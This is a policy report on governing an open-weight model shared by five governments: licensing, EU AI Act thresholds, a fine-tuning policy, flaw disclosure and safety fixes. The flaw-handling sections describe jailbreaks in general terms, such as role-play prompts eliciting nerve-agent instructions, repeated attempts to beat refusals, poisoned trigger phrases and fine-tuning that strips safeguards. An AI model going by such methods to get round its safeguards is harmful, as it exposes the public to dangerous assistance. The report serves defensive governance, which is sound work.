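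Meta's terms work best for a model with a single owner. Anyone whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, Google's Gemma terms let Google restrict use after a violation. If government A held such powers over the shared model, the other four governments would depend on A much as they would have depended on a company.

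The September 2025 use policy for Apertus is unusual because it forbids nothing. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus* page, it made each user responsible for personal data under data protection law. It also required users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL, which means covering the cost of claims that others bring against the universities over what the user did with the model. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative asks people to click "Agree" to both Apache 2.0 and a new use policy before downloading the weights.

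An indemnity makes sense for two universities that give a model away but is awkward among governments. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot sign an open-ended indemnity, because the law bars them from promising money that Congress has not approved. And if all five hosts helped to build the model, each would be promising to protect the other four and getting the same promise back. The hosts would do better to divide the costs in their founding agreement and leave the indemnity out of the public licence.

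### Who could enforce the terms

An open-source licence normally works through copyright. Copying someone's work without permission is unlawful, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, people can copy them without permission, and the conditions lose most of their force.

Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to qualify than ordinary code, because copyright requires a human author and an automatic procedure sets the weights during training. A developer could answer that people chose the data, the design and when to stop training. In the EU, a developer might also rely on the separate right that protects large investments in databases, if a court accepted that a file of weights is a database. Copyright is more likely to protect training code and documentation,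 but somebody who wants to misuse the model needs neither. The board should choose a licence on the assumption that copyright may not protect the weights.

A contract can impose terms without copyright, but only on people who agree to it. In *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argued that someone who accepts the Swiss use policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and that the next recipient then has to comply only with Apache 2.0. No court has ruled on this argument, but it fits the doubts that Chae and colleagues raise. US courts, they note, have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and Apache 2.0 leaves little room for restrictions in a separate document. A steward that wants a binding list of forbidden uses has to put it in the licence itself.

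The steward also needs the right to sue. Suppose A paid for the computing, a university in B ran the training, a laboratory in C wrote the safety examples and D's engineers made the adapters. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses its own contribution, and none automatically acts for the rest. In the United States, one co-owner of a copyright can usually sue alone, but can also give a third party permission to use the work without asking the others. In Germany, joint authors generally have to agree before they license the work. The practical solution is for every contributor to transfer its rights to the steward, or give it an exclusive licence, before training starts. Five governments and their contractors can manage that, but a project with a thousand volunteers probably cannot.

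The licence terms are harder to enforce when the user who breaks them is a government. The copyright holder can claim damages from the US federal government but cannot get an order to make it stop, and in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) the Supreme Court shielded US states from most claims for copyright damages. Courts in many countries let people sue a foreign government over its commercial dealings but not over its acts as a state, and lawyers could argue that a free public chatbot falls into either category. The five hosts can solve this among themselves by agreeing to arbitration and giving up immunity for disputes about the model, but that agreement would not cover a sixth government that downloads it.

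The steward cannot change the terms for copies it has already released under Apache 2.0, because the permission is irrevocable. It can publish its next version on stricter terms, but anyone who objects can keep using, improving and sharing the old one. A stricter licence may therefore leave more people on weights that the steward is not repairing.

All this makes a permissive licence the better choice for the five hosts. A RAIL-style licence would have some value because it would state what the hosts disapprove of and give a careful company's lawyers a reason to refuse a bad project. But the people most likely to build a weapon or run a fraud are unlikely to obey it. Of the permissive licences, Apache 2.0 has a slight advantage because it requires people to mark their changes.

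### Names, hosting and contracts

The steward has more control over the model's name than over its weights. Trademark law protects a registered name even if nobody owns the weights, and Apache 2.0 allows others to use a trademark only to describe where the work came from. The steward can therefore let hosts and companies use the name only for versions that pass its safety tests. A company whose version fails can still sell it and truthfully describe it as derived from the shared model, but cannot present it as the official version.

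A certification mark is a more formal version of the same idea. Its owner publishes a standard and lets others display the mark if their products meet it. EU law bars the owner from supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies. US law has a similar rule and also requires the owner to certify anyone who meets the standard. A steward that publishes the model should therefore leave a certification mark to a separate body, such as a testing institute. An ordinary trademark is quicker to set up, and the steward can hold it itself.

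The Llama approach also creates a problem with names. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for AI models that, like Meta's, would require developers who publish a derivative to start its name with the original model's name. This shows users where the derivative came from, but it would also put the shared name on a version whose maker had removed every safeguard, when the steward would want the name taken off.

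Losing the name may not worry a host much, because most citizens probably know the service as their government's chatbot and have never heard of the model behind it. The name matters more to companies that sell services to public bodies, especially if those bodies ask for it.

A government ministry that rents a chatbot from a company can use the purchasing contract to require a supported version of the model, installation of safety updates within seven days, and proof that the service has passed the shared tests. If the company fails to comply, the ministry can withhold payment or cancel the contract. The contract binds both parties because they signed it, regardless of who owns the weights. Under EU procurement rules, a ministry that asks for a particular label must also accept an equivalent one, so a label from a rival test of the same quality would count too.

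The steward could also influence hosts by granting or withdrawing official status. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the organisation as the official international deployer of Apertus. A steward could keep a public list of such services and remove any that stop installing fixes. Removal would hardly affect A, which has its own computers and users, but it would matter to a small company that wins customers through the list, or to a government like E if it relied on somebody else's machines.

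The steward can also give hosts early access to fixes, so that they are ready to install them on the day a flaw becomes public. Withholding this access as a penalty harms the host's users, who did not break the rules. If E breaks a reporting rule and gets the fix a week late, its users, who send 8 per cent of hosted requests, spend that week on a service with a known flaw. Removal from a public list is a better penalty for late paperwork. Exclusion from early access makes sense for a host or company that leaks confidential reports, because its access puts everyone else's users at risk.

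### Safety cards

A ministry needs to know what it is getting before it can insist on a safe version. Developers usually publish a model card, a page that describes how they built the model, how well it performs and where it fails. In a sample of 500 models, Chae and colleagues found a card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and a use policy for only 106. Alibaba has a use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Popular models had no better safety documentation than less popular ones, and the contents of a card depended mostly on who had made the model.

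The researchers counted 376 cards that contained safety-specific information. The true number is probably lower, because they searched for keywords. They found 256 cards with at least one term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but the search terms included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised the model's reasoning capabilities would have counted. Many of the real warnings were also too vague to use, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of what the developers had tested.

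The researchers propose a separate safety card. Developers would use it to list which other models supplied training examples or feedback, because a model can pick up another's refusal patterns without anyone intending it. They would also describe the safety training they did, state whether people or AI systems judged the answers, and report how the finished model responds to a direct harmful request, the same request inside a role-play, and one that builds up over several messages. The card would also include known failures, a contact for safety concerns and, optionally, benchmark scores.

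For a jointly hosted model, the most useful part of the card is the notice about derivatives. The card applies to only one release, so anyone who fine-tunes that release is supposed to repeat the safety tests and update the card rather than copy the old results. If C's card shows that C tested its version in only one of its two official languages, B knows to check the other language before borrowing that version.

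Developers fill in the card themselves and can leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits. They also say it is an open question whether such documents reduce misuse. Honesty is easier to check among five hosts, because one government can rerun a sample of another's tests.

### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the provider of a model released by a consortium is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. For the five governments, the provider will probably be the steward. If they have only a signed agreement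 and A coordinates the work, A may be the sole provider.

How heavy the duties are depends partly on the amount of computing used in training. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model reads) and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus read 15 trillion tokens, so

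6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus took 63 per cent of that.

Under the Commission's test, a third party that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means training that uses more than a third of the original computing, which for this model is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

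| Training of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Compared with original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host's fine-tuning | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| The training added in Apertus 1.5 | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 13% |
| Point at which a modifier becomes a provider | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Systemic-risk threshold | 23.8 trillion | 10²⁵ | 159% |

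A host could fine-tune the model on 10 billion tokens 500 times before reaching the one-third threshold. Even the training that produced Apertus 1.5 would have stayed well below the threshold if an outsider had done it. The threshold does not apply to that training because the Swiss team did it, and the Commission treats later training by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

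If the steward asks a laboratory in B to train a safety fix and then releases it, the fix counts as part of the original model and the steward has to keep the documentation current. If B trains the same fix only for its own service, B is modifying someone else's model and the one-third test applies to B. Even a modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

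The steward also has to keep a running total of the computation used to train the official model, because training throughout the model's life counts towards the systemic-risk threshold. With the added training in version 1.5, the total for the larger Apertus is about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on roughly another 6.8 trillion tokens would bring it to the threshold of 10²⁵. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

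Publishing the amount of computing used to train the original model helps the hosts. If a modifier does not know this figure and cannot estimate it, the one-third mark for a model below the systemic-risk threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on only about 80 billion tokens would reach that mark, and an ambitious national language project could easily use that many.

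The rule of thumb is a poor guide to safety. It measures computing power, and a few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while using very little. The Commission's broader wording about a significant change in systemic risk might in theory cover such a case, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and gives the one-third figure as the test. The hosts need their own rule, based on how the fine-tuned model behaves.

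Other duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that whoever modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. If D turns its chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants, D could take on a provider's duties without training anything. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and policing until 2 December 2027.

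#### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These exemptions do not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. Many open-source advocates apply a stricter standard that also requires training code and information about the data. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 40 models with available weights in May 2026 and found that none met the stricter standard.

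A licence loses the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Llama-style terms do. The European Commission does allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular users. A ban on developing nerve agents should therefore be acceptable, but not one on criticising the host governments, while a blanket ban on medical advice is a borderline case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that adding contract terms to an open licence can put the exemption at risk, so the hosts should keep any list of forbidden uses short.

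The Commission treats requiring personal data to download a model much like charging for it, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A steward can therefore collect email addresses on the download form to warn people about flaws, but it may lose the exemption if it also uses them to send a newsletter or find customers.

Without the exemption, the steward would have to write technical documentation that a well-run public project should produce anyway. That is a reason to keep a sensible safety term even if it means losing the exemption, though doubts about enforcing the term remain.

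Mayer Brown notes that the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including through fines, on 2 August 2026, and that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Apertus came out a month too late to qualify for the extra time. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to keep relying on technical discussions with developers and to use its formal powers where voluntary compliance fails. The thresholds may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing them was among the Commission's priorities for the year, so a steward should check the current thresholds before planning a large training run.

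### A fine-tuning policy for the five hosts

The draft below assumes that the steward owns the shared name and releases the weights under Apache 2.0. The hosts accept the policy in their founding agreement, so it binds them as a contract. Companies that want to use the name accept clauses 2, 3 and 5 to 7 in a trademark licence. The deadlines are judgement calls.

1. A host may change its own system prompt, filters and reference documents, and may fine-tune the model for its own service, without asking anyone.
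2. Within seven days of putting a fine-tuned version into service, the host tells the steward which official version it started from, what the fine-tuning was for, how many tokens it used, and how the model scored on the shared safety tests before and after.
3. A host reports any safety flaw within one day of finding it, whether or not its own fine-tuning caused the flaw.
4. A host tells the steward in advance if its fine-tuning will exceed 1 trillion tokens in total, or if it plans to use the model for a purpose that the law treats as high-risk.
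5. A fine-tuned version may carry the shared name, followed by the host's own, if it starts from a version that the steward still supports, passes the shared safety tests and has a public safety card.
6. A version loses the shared name if it fails those tests, or lacks a fix that the board has approved, and the host does not correct the problem within 30 days. It loses the name at once if the host concealed a change.
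7. A host that loses the name removes it within 14 days. It keeps its weights, its vote and its access to fixes, and it may describe its version as derived from the shared model.

Hosts report after they fine-tune because requiring advance approval would create a queue. C may also want to teach the model its court terminology, which the engineers in A could not usefully review. The limit of 1 trillion tokens is a fifth of the amount at which a host would become a provider under EU law, so a host that reaches the limit still has time to get legal advice.

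The tests in clauses 5 and 6 should cover only the dangerous tasks that all five governments have listed in writing. Otherwise governments can use the threat of losing the name to put pressure on each other in disputes over what counts as safety. A host that loses the name keeps its vote and still receives fixes, because its users still need protection and the other hosts will want it to come back.

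Suppose C fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of court judgments. EU law places no new obligations on C as a model provider. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data is harmless. C finds that its version refuses 91 per cent of requests for help with nerve agents, down from 98 per cent and below the agreed pass mark. C reports this within a day, puts a filter in front of the model and has 30 days to restore the refusal rate. If it misses the deadline, C has to drop the shared name, but it can keep using the version for its 15 per cent of hosted requests.

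## Receiving and ranking reports of flaws

C has a day to tell the steward's technical team that its fine-tuned version has become worse at refusing requests about nerve agents. Other reports will come from researchers, users and companies with private copies, many of whom will use AI to search for flaws. The team has to decide whether each reported flaw is real, how urgent it is and whom to tell before a fix exists.

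### Three kinds of report

Bugs in the serving software are the easiest flaws to classify. In March 2026 the security firm X41 reported one in LiteLLM, a program that passes users' requests to language models. Openwall (2026), which runs security mailing lists for open-source software, logged it as an escape from the sandbox around LiteLLM's guardrails. Bugs like this belong in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can be sure they mean the same one. More than 530 organisations can assign the numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

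A weakness in the model itself fits the CVE catalogue less well. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules forbid rejecting a flaw solely because the product uses AI. But they also advise against assigning a CVE number to a way of bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific error. A model's trained refusals are imperfect in this sense, so most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse) probably would not get a number.

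NVIDIA goes further and argues that CVE numbers should almost never apply to models, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attack it in certain well-known ways and a number for one model would add no information. NVIDIA publishes models itself and has an interest in keeping the list short, but its argument is sound for jailbreaks in general. The argument is weak for a flaw specific to one release. If someone poisoned a training file so that a certain phrase switched off the shared model's refusals, other models wouldn't have the flaw, the steward could remove it, and people with private copies would need to know which versions contained it. The CVE rules allow a number for a product that someone has tampered with, and under those rules assigners should favour giving one when they can't decide.

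The rules require a single number for all products that share the same vulnerable code. If assigners treated weights the same way, one number could also cover the official model and every derivative that still has the flaw, but nobody has settled whether they should. The CVE Board has discussed the need for precise guidance on AI assignments, and Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, called it unclear whether the programme was ready to capture such flaws adequately.

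A catalogue cannot help when governments disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. D may complain that the model calls a 1990s operation by D's army a massacre, while historians in B say the word is accurate. D's request goes to the board unless the behaviour breaks one of the hosts' written rules. The number of governments that complain is a poor guide to whether a rule has been broken. If the model gives the wrong dose of paracetamol only in E's language, E alone will notice, but the answer is wrong under everyone's rules.

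| Kind of report | Where to record it | Who ranks it | Keep it secret before a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the serving software | CVE | The software's developers and the technical team | Yes, for days |
| Weakness in the model | The steward's own list, and CVE if an assigner accepts it | The technical team | Yes, and the working attack for longer |
| Behaviour the hosts disagree about | The board's public agenda | The board | No |

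### Proposals for AI flaw reports

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues proposed a disclosure system that would also cover AI flaws outside ordinary software security. Researchers would fill in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

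Legal protection for researchers matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone can test a private copy without an account or permission. Researchers would still need that protection before probing a host's live service. An open model has a greater need for a shared reporting centre, since a flaw in the base model may affect every host and every model derived from it.

Developers and coordinators have adopted parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeated their protections against biological or chemical misuse. These programmes covered the companies' own closed models and a narrow set of harms. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure among software makers, published a single notice about two jailbreak techniques that worked on several companies'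 chatbots. This resembles the shared distribution Longpre's group wanted, but CERT/CC used its existing process.

The CVE Program's newest AI scheme, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their AI systems discover. This should help with bugs in the serving software but do little for weaknesses in models.

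*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The five hosts should therefore give the steward one public address for reports rather than rely on five national offices.

### From intake to publication

Linux shows how independent organisations can handle secret reports of flaws in software they all use. Its developers maintain a common kernel, and distributors such as Debian, Red Hat and Amazon ship their own versions. The kernel's security team gets flaws fixed. A separate private mailing list, linux-distros, lets about twenty distributors prepare their fixes before a flaw becomes public.

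The Linux kernel security team is a small group of developers who receive reports by email and bring in whoever maintains the affected code. LWN.net's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work* explains that they act as individuals and may not tell even their employers about a problem until the team has resolved it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires every report to give the exact affected versions, a description, the conditions that trigger the problem and a way to reproduce it. A report about the shared model should also include the fingerprint of the weights file, any adapter, the system prompt, the filter, the language and the settings that control randomness. Without these details, whoever investigates may spend days searching the official weights for a flaw that exists only in C's derivative.

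Someone then has to acknowledge the report, because a reporter who hears nothing may publish. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* tells reporters to write again after 48 hours of silence, and assigns each administrative and technical job to a named member. Oracle confirms receipt, with Wind River as backup. Red Hat develops and shares fixes, and the backup post for that job is vacant. Five governments could divide the work the same way, and would probably also find clerical posts easier to fill than engineering ones.

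AI has greatly increased the number of reports. Kernel maintainers used to receive two or three a week and in 2026 received five to ten a day, according to TechSpot (2026). Many are duplicates because people who write to a private list cannot see what others have sent, according to a Tom's Hardware article on complaints by Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July also complained of false positives and invented findings. Under the kernel's rules, maintainers may ignore poor reports, and people who use AI should check that their test case reproduces the flaw before they report it. The steward should adopt the same rules, but let each host's help desk build the test case for ordinary citizens, such as someone who has seen the chatbot repeat a person's address.

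Reproducing a flaw takes longer with a model than with most software, because the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Suppose a jailbreak works in 5 per cent of attempts. There is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten attempts all fail, so a team that stops there will usually dismiss a genuine report. The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5 per cent after 60 attempts. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success. The hosts can check each other's results more easily than companies with closed models can. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper similarly argue in The Wire China that the United States and China don't have to trust each other's tests, since each can examine the same open weights.

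#### How long the secret lasts

The two Linux groups count the secrecy period from different events. The kernel team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and coordinated installation. The linux-distros list allows 14 days from the first message, whether or not a fix exists, though fewer than seven is preferred. If a reporter writes to both on 1 March and the fix is ready on 20 March, the list's deadline passes on 15 March, five days before the fix is ready. The kernel's rule would normally allow secrecy until 27 March. The kernel documentation therefore advises reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

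To join the list, distributors need users outside their own organisation, someone to vouch for them, and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Applicants make their case on a public mailing list. The ten-day rule would make sense for hosts too. If E takes a month to install an update, telling it about a flaw a few days early doesn't protect its users and makes a leak more likely.

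Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They can't share it with the rest of their organisation, and they can't quietly release the fix early, since an outsider could work out the flaw from it. A member that leaks information has to tell the reporter and the list at once, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

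Openwall's log for January to October 2026 contains 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The first seven months had 91 reports, compared with 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). Some embargoes ran far over the limit. One kernel flaw stayed on the list for almost 50 days, and a report whose author had asked for 90 days of secrecy reached the public list after 58 days, with a subject line describing it as "AI slop". Other embargoes ended early. The person who reported the kernel flaw Dirty Frag in May asked for five days, but the fix was already visible in public code, and the embargo ended after four hours because somebody recognised what the fix repaired.

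AI also makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw during an embargo, as LWN.net noted in *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*. The kernel's documentation now says to treat any bug found with AI as public, but not to post the reproducer. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, considered that policy too extreme for its volunteers and cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. For the shared model, 30 days from the report is a sensible maximum embargo. Anyone can run the same search on the published weights, so a longer embargo would mostly keep the flaw from people who want to protect themselves.

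#### Telling the hosts and the public

The Linux arrangement leaves a gap between the two groups. This spring, the disclosure of a kernel flaw called Copy Fail left distributors rushing to respond. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, then explained on a public list that the security team's job ends when the fix enters the main code. "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone," Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote. Whoever reports a flaw therefore has to warn the distributors. The five hosts should give this job to the steward's technical team, because a researcher in another country can't know which governments run which version.

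When an embargo ends, linux-distros requires the reporter to publish enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw. A working exploit can follow up to 30 days later. The kernel team prefers to release security fixes without labelling them, and Yves-Alexis Perez complained in a May discussion that distributors then miss some. Leaving fixes unlabelled would be worse for an open model, because people with private copies won't download new weights unless someone gives them a reason.

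A jailbreak keeps working on the old weights even after an update fixes it. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the steward should publish the affected versions and the kind of harm, but withhold the prompt indefinitely. Makers of derivative models could give the team access to a running copy, and the team would test the jailbreak on it and tell them only whether the model passed.

### When a government would rather use the flaw

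A host's intelligence service may want to exploit a flaw that its technical colleagues are trying to repair. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after somebody stole the agency's attack tool. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used that tool, disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close US ally. The United States and Britain have since published procedures for deciding which flaws to disclose, and both procedures let the government keep some secret.

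Governments have little reason to hoard jailbreaks for the shared model, because a state that wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can remove the refusals from its own copy. A bug that exposes the conversations of B's foreign ministry, or a hidden phrase that makes E's chatbot reveal confidential documents, is much more valuable. The protections should focus on flaws like these.

Some governments also require people to report flaws to them. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have given makers of network products two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud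 for six months because the company had not told it promptly. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that organisations connected to China's intelligence ministry had access to such reports. A host under a law like this might be free to warn the steward but not the other four governments.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency about a flaw once they learn that someone is exploiting it. In a reply in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Kroah-Hartman predicted that all projects would be reporting their security fixes to the EU by the end of 2027, which would go further than this duty.

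Kroah-Hartman's answer to governments is to give nobody advance notice. In slides for a 2023 talk, *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, Kroah-Hartman described every early-warning list as a leak and asked of any such list for widely used software, "why would your government allow it to exist?" A message copied in an online discussion, *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, also gives a legal reason, which is that giving no advance notice was the only policy all the government agencies involved would accept. The claim that every list leaks is too strong, since the linux-distros list has operated for years. But that list's experience may not apply to the model's hosts, because its members are mostly companies and volunteers, while the hosts are governments with their own spies.

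The hosts could sign a binding duty not to exploit reported flaws, modelled on the linux-distros mailing list's rule that members use reports only to make repairs. The duty would have to bind each government as a whole, because a promise by the digital ministry would not cover the intelligence service. The other hosts could rarely prove a breach, since the accused government could say that its intelligence service had found the flaw independently. But the duty would still give that government's engineers a legal ground for refusing a colleague's request to misuse a report.

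Restricting who sees a report does more to prevent leaks. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing it on. If each of the five hosts briefs ten people, the chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent. If only eight employees of the steward know, it is 4 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the risk of briefing every government on the first day. A host also can't hand over a report it hasn't received, even if national law requires disclosure. The steward would still have to hand it over if it were based in a country with such a law, as would any employee the law covers.

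Giving hosts less notice before a flaw becomes public reduces the remaining risk. If the hosts get seven days' warning and one must report to its state within two days, that state could have five days to use the flaw against the others. With 48 hours' warning, the state might learn of the flaw only just before the public does. But every host would then have to test and install the fix in two days, which a large ministry may struggle to do.

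The best arrangement for software bugs combines all three. The steward's team keeps the report to itself until a patch works, gives every host the patch at the same hour, and publishes 48 hours later. The duty not to exploit the bug still applies in case these steps fail. A dangerous jailbreak needs different treatment because new weights may take weeks. The team should send the hosts an emergency filter within a day and keep the jailbreak prompt to itself. The hosts can guess the subject from what the filter blocks, but a government gains little from that.

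### Relying on one country's catalogue

The CVE catalogue of software flaws nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government. On 15 April, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency then extended it for 11 months. No other country had a vote on the funding, although companies and governments worldwide use the catalogue's ID numbers for flaws to check whether their systems need a patch.

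Europeans were already building alternatives. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched GCVE, which lets participating organisations issue numbers without waiting for a central office. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency formally opened the European Vulnerability Database, which has its own numbers but takes much of its information from CVE. If Washington had shut CVE down, the database would have survived but with far fewer new entries. CVE kept going and approved new rules in August 2026, but Cybersecurity Dive described it this year as still recovering from the crisis.

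The steward can protect itself with little effort by giving every flaw its own number, listing any CVE or European number beside it, and keeping copies of the list on all five hosts' servers. It needs such a list anyway for weaknesses that CVE won't accept. It could also apply to become a CVE assigner, which would give it the first chance to number flaws in its own model. It couldn't use that position to stop a publicly known flaw from getting a number, because if an assigner refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme decides.

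### Ranking three reports

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show how urgent the fix is. Suppose the steward's team receives these three reports on the same morning.

| Report | Severity | Reach | Ease of repair | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serving-software bug shows users parts of other people's conversations | High | A, C and E, with 63% of hosted requests | A tested patch is ready | First |
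| A role-play prompt produces nerve-agent instructions in 5% of attempts | Very high | All five hosts and every private copy | A filter takes a day, new weights about a month | Second, on the same day |
| The model calls an operation by D's army a massacre | Disputed | D's 12% of hosted requests, by D's account | D can change its own system prompt in minutes | None; it goes to the board |

The leak ranks above the nerve-agent prompt because it is exposing real people's conversations now on three government services, and installing the patch would end it completely there. A filter for the prompt would not change private copies of the model. Severity and reach alone would reverse the ranking. If the team scores the prompt 10 out of 10 for severity and the leak 7, multiplying each score by the share of hosted requests affected gives 10 for the prompt and 4.4 for the leak. If different engineers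 handle software and models, the team should start on both at once.

The team would instead send out the filter first if the leak had no patch and would take a month to fix, or if there was evidence that somebody was using the nerve-agent prompt on a host's service. In either case, the team also starts on a correction to the weights for the board to vote on.

The leak may matter more to some hosts than to others. A's caseworkers type medical histories into the chatbot, while E uses it to answer tourists' questions about museums. The team should rank the flaw by its effect on the worst-affected host, because A could lose a great deal by waiting for the patch and E loses little by installing it early.

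D may insist that the third report is an emergency, especially just before an election. D can change its own system prompt that morning, but the other four hosts will keep the model's wording unless the board votes to change it.

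## Making and testing a safety update

The steward's technical team has a day to add a filter that blocks the nerve-agent prompt for the five hosts' users, and about a month to produce corrected weights for the board to vote on. The team could also use a new system prompt, an adapter, or training that removes the dangerous knowledge from the model. These fixes differ in cost, in how many harmless requests they interfere with, and in how well they still work after someone fine-tunes the model.

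### How each kind of fix works

Changing the system prompt takes very little work. The host adds an instruction such as "Do not help anyone make a chemical weapon". But the model isn't guaranteed to follow the instruction, and a cleverly written request can override it. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that the instruction "Generate safe responses" only slightly reduced toxic output from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more specific instruction might work better, but the team shouldn't rely on one to fix a dangerous flaw.

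A filter is usually a small model that gives each request or reply a risk score, and the serving software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is for help with a weapon, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of everything else. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones, misses 5 and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are therefore harmless, even though the filter classifies about 99 per cent of all requests correctly. A filter on replies can be more accurate because the reply shows whether the model gave instructions, but users have to wait while it is checked.

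Engineers make an adapter by training only its thin tables of extra weights. Arif and colleagues tested an even smaller patch of 50 "virtual tokens" that the software places before the user's text. The patch works like a system prompt, except that training sets its numbers directly and they need not correspond to any words.

The researchers trained the patch in two stages. In the first, it learned to make the flawed model copy a safer model's answers. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, in which the patch learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and training made the safer answer more likely relative to the other. The researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly safer.

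| Fix for toxic output in Llama-2-7B | Numbers added | Training time | Added running time | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 40 million | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |
| Thinnest possible adapter | 2.5 million | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
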